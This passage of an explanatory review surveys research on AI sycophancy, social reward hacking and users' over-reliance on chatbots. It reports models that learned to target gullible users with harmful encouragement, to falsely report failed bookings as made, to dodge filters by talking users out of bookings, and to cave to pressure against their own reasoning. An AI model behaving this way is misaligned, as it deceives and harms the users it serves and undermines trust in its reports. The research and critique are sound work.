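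At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour under the right conditions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence. In another task, when its booking tool failed without the user seeing, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree strongly with a user's politics, however extreme.

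The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. But the targeting also appeared without that description, so the model could pick up other differences between the two groups.

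The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety examples barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. A model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

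The experiment is good evidence that optimisation can find and exploit a weakness in the ratings. It can't show how common that weakness is, because the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. They judged that a trial with real users would be ethically doubtful and too costly. The models are also small and old, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed the same behaviour.

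*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations on Claude.ai that had the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Such conversations were a small minority, but they got a thumbs-up from users more often than conversations in general did. In a separate test on synthetic prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored a more disempowering reply above a less disempowering one. The thumbs-up ratings show that users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them, but they don't show that Claude seeks those users out.

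Current models do adjust how much they agree based on cues about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models messages from invented users and measured how often the models agreed with claims they should have corrected or doubted. On average, the models did this 14% of the time when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34% when she seemed closed to it. This is much milder than the targeting in the therapy experiment, and people do it too, but it makes models less likely to correct the users who least want to be corrected.

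### Social reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its makers did not intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases because it earns points for cleaning up the mess. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Hannah Rose Kirk of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues, extends the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to raise its short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The reward might be a higher rating, a longer conversation or the disclosure of something private.

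Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can learn to recognise and guard against a swindler. They also note that standard training treats human preferences as fixed, whereas a long relationship with a chatbot can change them. If months of praise make a user less tolerant of criticism, the user will rate critical answers lower, and those ratings will be used to train the next model.

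The definition requires evidence that is hard to get. A flattering reply that wins a thumbs-up meets the first half of the definition, but the second half requires long-term harm, and most experiments last less than an hour. Sycophancy is much easier to measure, which is partly why researchers know more about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

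The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In the formula's terms, r was a mixture of signals, and the part that favoured agreement had gained influence. OpenAI's account doesn't report a test that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

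OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. It had relied too heavily on user approval both in training the model and in deciding to launch it.

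By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which amounts to trying to put some of W back into r.

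OpenAI had not asked for a model that flatters users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. The episode is strong evidence that a company can produce a manipulative product against its own written policy, but weaker evidence that commercial pressure is harmless, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were an attractive training signal to a company that wanted users to like its product.

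### Do the raters really prefer flattery?

The simplest explanation of sycophancy is that people like being agreed with, so models trained on their ratings learn to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, tested this on three datasets of people's choices between replies. In one from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

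Much of this preference is harmless, because it often appeared where the user was right. Agreeing that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, for instance, is accurate. But when users made unsound claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. Which raters a company chooses, and what it asks them, may matter more than any universal taste for flattery. The team did not train a model on these preferences, so it couldn't say how much training would magnify a small one.

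A stand-in rater can add its own bias. The same researchers had Claude Opus write marking schemes for attractive values such as empathy and supportiveness. The scheme for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with schemes for 20 such values, and again with schemes for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The difference was modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Values chosen at random did not consistently raise or lower inappropriate agreement.

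The largest effect came after training, from what the chatbot knew about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before her message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Using somebody else's profile made little difference. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles were synthetic and neatly written. A real product's memory is patchier, so the effect in daily use could well be smaller.

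### Flattering advice and real quarrels

Much of the alarm about sycophancy comes from rare cases in which a chatbot's agreement reinforced a delusion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ordinary use of chatbots, asking who was right in an argument.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across their tests, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case from the study in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer said that visitors are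 supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot's instructions made it either about as sycophantic as commercial models or not sycophantic.

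| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of having been in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants in the sycophantic groups rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After discussing a real conflict, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions. In the non-sycophantic groups, 75% of participants' letters to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic groups.

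Participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but its flattery changed their judgment just as much. Making the reply warm and informal or flat and machine-like also made no difference. The effect depended on whether the reply took the user's side. Both results bear on what a warning label could do. The effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective, and participants often used words like "fair" and "honest" to describe a chatbot that was echoing them.

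The experiments compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, but included no neutral group and no group without advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more contrite. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some users who felt more justified may have had good reason. Users also reported their intentions right after the chat, so the study doesn't show how many apologies the endorsement prevented.

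*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who got no advice. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, after first saying which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together with the chatbot than without it. Most of the 249 experts surveyed for the study had predicted the reverse.

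The likely reason is that a biased adviser still passes on information, and users may allow for the bias. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people lost the benefit of its advice but did no worse than with no advice. This result may not apply to a quarrel. Someone choosing an investment can learn facts from a chatbot, but a chatbot that hears one side of a marital dispute has few facts to offer beyond what the user has told it.

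### Users can dislike flattery

Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to curb sycophancy, because users reward it. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports users' complaints about ChatGPT, including one from someone who found the praise annoying and no longer trusted its evaluations. Other users valued the validation, and some said it helped their mental health.

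*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. About 400 people then each discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the others, but neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one.

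These results are consistent because the experiments compared different things. People rate a chatbot lower for opposing them, as Cheng's participants did, but they don't rate it higher for flattering them more than an ordinary chatbot does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a clue about what they are rewarding. After 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

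A company therefore has little to gain from making its chatbot more flattering, and may lose some approval by making it less so. That would tend to keep sycophancy roughly constant, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in it since 2024 when they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

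### How current models hold up under pressure

Tests that ask a single question understate the problem, because users argue back. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The user held a false belief in one set of 100 conversations and a stereotype in the other. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model ended up asserting the user's view as true.

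| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include two to eight conversations per model in which the model didn't give the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have favoured its own score, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The results in the five-turn columns are still bad, and they are closer to everyday use because few real users would repeat a mistake 24 times.

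Emotional appeals weakened the models' position more often than other tactics did. Some models also seemed to give in even when their reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left out the correction. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in. Such reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but the pattern looks more like a trained habit of pleasing people than like ignorance.

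### Training against it

AI laboratories now treat sycophancy as a fault to train away. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, a 2026 study of 106 models, notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, which changes the reward r in the formula.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate rose from 9% to 18% when the user pushed back, which happened most often in conversations about relationships. One common failure was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

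Anthropic then created synthetic relationship conversations based on the ways users had pushed back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, without considering user approval. Anthropic tested the next models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already begun to flatter the user, which makes it harder for a model to change course. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

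Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to this training alone. Its grader was also a Claude model, and a stand-in rater can itself favor agreement, as the marking scheme for "social harmony" did. Still, the result is encouraging because it came from changing what the training rewarded and did not depend on users learning to prefer criticism.

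## Over-reliance and misplaced trust: how they arise and how they are measured

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. Training against sycophancy makes some mistakes rarer, but every model still makes mistakes, so users have to decide which answers to believe. In experiments, people often judge answers by features such as length or friendliness, which have little to do with accuracy.

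### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

A person can rely on a system without trusting it. A nurse may distrust a dosing program but follow it because the hospital requires it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers commonly define trust as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, which a questionnaire can measure. Researchers measure reliance by comparing what people decide with what the system advised.

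Trust is misplaced when it exceeds a system's reliability or does not track it. Someone who trusts a chatbot as much on drug interactions as on capital cities, where it is more reliable, has misplaced some of her trust, even if her average level is about right. Over-reliance means acting on a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Their rates are the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts and the share of right outputs that she rejects. Some researchers also use "over-reliance" for letting a system make a decision it should not make at all, which is harder to count.

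### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user accepts 88 of its answers and rejects the other 12. She works those 12 questions out herself and gets six right, sometimes by arriving at the answer she had rejected.

| | AI right (80 answers) | AI wrong (20 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 16 |
| User rejects and works it out herself | 8 | 4 |
| Error rate | Under-reliance: 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | Over-reliance: 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |

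Her final accuracy is 72 plus half of 12, or 78%, so she would have done better to copy the AI every time. If she had accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, she would have reached 90%.

Now suppose the company makes the AI friendlier without changing its answers. She accepts 19 of the 20 wrong ones, so over-reliance rises from 80% to 95%. She works out only nine questions for herself, and her accuracy falls by 1.5 points to 76.5%. A drop that small could easily be missed in an experiment that measured only her accuracy, and a test of the AI alone would show no change.

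In general, the accuracy of the user and the AI together is

accuracy = p(1 − u) + s[pu + (1 − p)(1 − o)]

where p is the share of questions the AI gets right, u is under-reliance, o is over-reliance, and s is the user's accuracy on the questions she works out herself. It follows that extra over-reliance costs s(1 − p) times the increase. It does most damage when the AI is often wrong and the user could have done better alone.

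Counting accepted answers can overstate reliance, because some users would have made the same mistake unaided. Better experiments therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. The final answer still may not show how someone reached it, since a person who checks the AI's answer and a person who copies it will both be right if the AI was. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites research in which signs of over-reliance appeared in people's behaviour during a conversation but not in their results.

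### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known demonstration of over-reliance is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room, where they filled in a survey with the door closed. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and directing them to an exit at the back of the building, instead of the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it.

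Schneier's Belfer Center essay uses this result as evidence that "robots can naturally hack our trust". According to the essay, all 26 had just watched the robot navigate badly, but Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the robot went to the wrong room and drove in circles only "in some cases". Forty-two people took part in total, including some who saw other kinds of failure. Thirty-seven of them followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

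Most of the volunteers were students, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot. Following it could have been reasonable, since a machine labelled as an emergency guide might well lead to a safer exit. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the team as calling its result "preliminary evidence".

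The robot did not look human, so people can over-rely on a machine without seeing it as a person. The study provides less evidence about chatbots, whose users usually have time to think and are not in an emergency.

### What the model knows and what the user thinks it knows

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers before it prints one, and these probabilities give some information about how likely its answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches the user. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanation but not its probabilities. Each person judged 40 answers, estimating how likely each was to be correct.

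The researchers measured two things. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. To calculate the error, they sorted the estimates into groups by confidence and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in group m and N is the total. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% are right, that group has a gap of 30 points. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

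The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while users scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Users were also worse calibrated, mainly because they were too confident about the answers to the multiple-choice exam questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence, but not why users could hardly tell good answers from bad ones. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' certainty varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, probably fewer than users had reason to expect.

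### Length, stated confidence and fluency

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors. They varied how long GPT-3.5's explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations ran to about 115 words and short ones to 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Giving any explanation also raised confidence. Discrimination, or how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference too small to be meaningful.

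Stated confidence also strongly affected how much people believed an answer. They believed "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure", whichever model had written the answer. This is sensible if the words match the model's real chance of being right. In an analysis of only the cases where they did match, users were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly, because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across all the experiments, when users gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful mostly helps people who can work out the answer or ask someone who knows.

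These models are several generations old, but the gap between confidence and accuracy remains. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that it is particularly evident when models work as agents and must repeatedly decide whether to act, check a result or ask for help. Users may never see the doubtful steps an agent takes.

The evidence about fluency is less direct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* attributes people's lack of scepticism partly to fluent conversation. It cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, when it knew personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. A better test would present the same facts and reasons in both fluent and clumsy prose.

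*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversation with a language model to a one-line message that stated only which answer the assistant favoured. The conversation was substantially more persuasive. The conversation also included arguments and replies to objections, so fluency may account for only some of the difference.

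### Sources and the appearance of expertise

References make an answer look well researched. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how references affected 46 physicians working in dermatology. The study's assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. For each of 16 questions, the physicians answered alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

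CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. To measure reliance, Chanda and colleagues counted only the cases where following the advice would have changed the result.

| | A source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
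| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Paying attention to the sources was reasonable, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But it also made the physicians vulnerable to wrong answers that came with a convincing reference, and they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases.

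There were only 23 such cases, and the researchers did not assign references at random. Physicians who had already come to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favorably, so some of the link could come from agreement influencing their view of the sources. The physicians were also answering exam-style questions rather than treating patients.

People may also credit AI with expertise before it has shown any. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or another participant. The model persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human. The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't compare the model with experts.

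*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested belief in AI's ability to predict people. It used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a player may take one box or two, and a predictor has already filled one of them or left it empty, depending on what it expects the player to do. An AI's prediction led some of the 1,305 participants to give up a guaranteed reward, and the effect was still detectable after the predictions had repeatedly failed. Philosophers disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's paradox, so giving up the reward isn't clearly a mistake, but deferring to the predictor is harder to defend when it keeps failing.

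People sometimes accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Accurate advice raised their scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people with no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

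### Warmth affects both the model and the user

A friendly manner could lead people into error by making the model produce more wrong answers or, as in the worked example, by making people accept more of them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training a model to sound warmer affects its accuracy. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. After this training, error rates rose on every kind of test, by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia.

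The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees with her. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, a range mostly above these averages.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge, so the training had not just made them less capable overall. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar effect, but a smaller and less consistent one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting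 each other, and that models learn both habits together.

The results are good evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it must, since a company could reward both at once. The training was simpler than what large companies do, so the results may apply best to small companion firms that adapt an existing model to sound affectionate.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects users. The study gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, and the chatbot suggested right answers to three and wrong answers to the other three. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while the neutral version gave the same information plainly. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

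When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Yet people who used the warm version were not clearly less accurate than those who used the neutral one, probably because each question had three wrong options and someone who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still choose another wrong one. Agreement with right answers rose by a similar amount, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The result for wrong answers was only moderately strong and was one of many that the researchers tested, so it needs repeating.

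Reinecke argues in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that people trust a human-like AI far more and so have more trouble spotting its errors. Placani (2024) likewise argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that seeing AI as human distorts judgments of trust. In a game run by Schimmelpfennig's team, human-like cues did not raise trust, but Yazan's result suggests that people may agree with a warm chatbot more often even if they don't trust it more.

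The two effects could add up. Suppose warmth raises the AI's errors in the worked example from 20 to 27 in 100, about the increase Ibrahim's team measured, and raises over-reliance from 80% to 95%. The user's accuracy then falls from 78% to 70%. About six of those eight points come from the extra errors and two from her greater readiness to accept them. The rise in over-reliance is invented, but the calculation suggests that a company worried about warmth should test its model's accuracy at least as carefully as its users' trust.

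### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Over-reliance could do the most obvious harm in health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants in the trial had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

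| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario by itself | 94.9% on average |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant includes one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for those with one. Chatbots made no clear difference to whether participants chose the right course of action, which they did only 43% of the time.

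Over-reliance explains only part of this failure. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Participants also under-relied on the models, often leaving out of their answers relevant conditions that a model had mentioned. They had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions too. Only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant, and the share was barely higher, at 39%, among the conditions participants finally listed.

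The errors also sometimes came from the models. Two people sent a model very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. The second piece of advice would have put the person in danger only if they trusted it.

The participants were not ill and the models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Participants' difficulty in knowing what to mention may persist with newer models, because it doesn't depend on the model's medical knowledge. A chatbot that asks the right questions can help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested one that gathers background information before an appointment and lists questions for the clinician. In 866 conversations with 802 American adults,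 both this chatbot and an ordinary one on the same model gave safe and appropriate answers, but the visit-preparation chatbot helped more. Google's researchers ran the trial on Google's own product, and preparing for a visit is a safer task than deciding whether to see a clinician.

Evidence from real conversations is less reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined people's health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries, including India and Nigeria. In each country, 52% to 62% of users received at least one response that the study classed as high-risk. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms, conditions and care, but 8% to 12% for general health information. The study didn't measure what people did with the advice. Some will have ignored it or asked a doctor, but where doctors are scarce, the chatbot is more likely to be the only adviser.

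### Do people learn when not to trust?

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might gradually learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this with hard science, logic and probability questions. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people on the fifth question.

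When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted their trust well. A model with a perfect record persuaded 67% of them, and a model that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the first model persuaded 38% and the second 48%, not a significant difference. These participants couldn't tell that the second model was unreliable, even after following its wrong advice four times in a row or arguing against it four times.

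The fifth question in those two experiments was the one each participant had felt least sure about, so the figures probably overstate how easily people change their minds. The students in the first experiment had only five conversations with the model, and might have learned more over a longer period. But the main finding makes sense, because people cannot learn from errors they don't discover. Reliance began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A programmer gets that evidence quickly when code fails to run, but someone who asks how to handle a difficult sister may never find out whether the advice was good.

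### When errors become rare

A high over-reliance rate does not prove that someone is using AI badly, because models keep improving and relying on them becomes more reasonable as they do. A user who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 99 times in 100 would be right 99% of the time. Her over-reliance rate would be 100%, yet she would still do much better than the more sceptical user in the worked example.

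Checking also pays less as errors become rarer. It is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

where 1 − p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on the error and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and always works, and that an undetected error wastes an hour. If 20% of answers are wrong, each check saves 12 minutes on average. If 1% are wrong, it saves 36 seconds, and a sensible person stops checking. If the error could be a fatal dose of medicine, she should carry on.

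The best policy, then, is to check according to the stakes and the difficulty of the question, but people don't seem to do this. Of the 199 participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 consulted a non-AI website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. They checked the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as its right ones. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and warmth had no clear effect. Consulting non-AI websites was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

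When errors are rare, users also have little chance to learn which kinds of question produce them. Someone who has stopped checking a chatbot's answers because it is good at recipes and emails may not check its answers on tax or medicine either. Newer models aren't always safer in practice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that the share of high-risk responses rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, before falling in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, which would explain the rise even if the models were no less capable. In that case, improvement would have led users to take bigger risks.

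Under-reliance gets less attention but is also common. The physicians in Chanda's study rejected CORA's correct advice in 36% of the cases where it would have fixed their mistake, almost exactly as often as they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. Yazan's participants tended to reject the chatbot's answer when they thought a question was too hard for it, even when the answer was right. Bean's participants dismissed relevant diagnoses. As models improve, these rejections will do more harm, because a larger share of the rejected answers will be correct. People mostly lack a way to tell good answers from bad ones, so telling them to trust AI less would reduce over-reliance but cause more of these mistakes.

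### Misjudgment and exploitation

Most of the errors in these experiments benefited nobody. Researchers planted some, and others were ordinary model mistakes. A person who believes a chatbot's wrong diagnosis has misjudged the chatbot, but it would be odd to say the company has hacked her, since it gains nothing from her mistake and may lose her as a customer.

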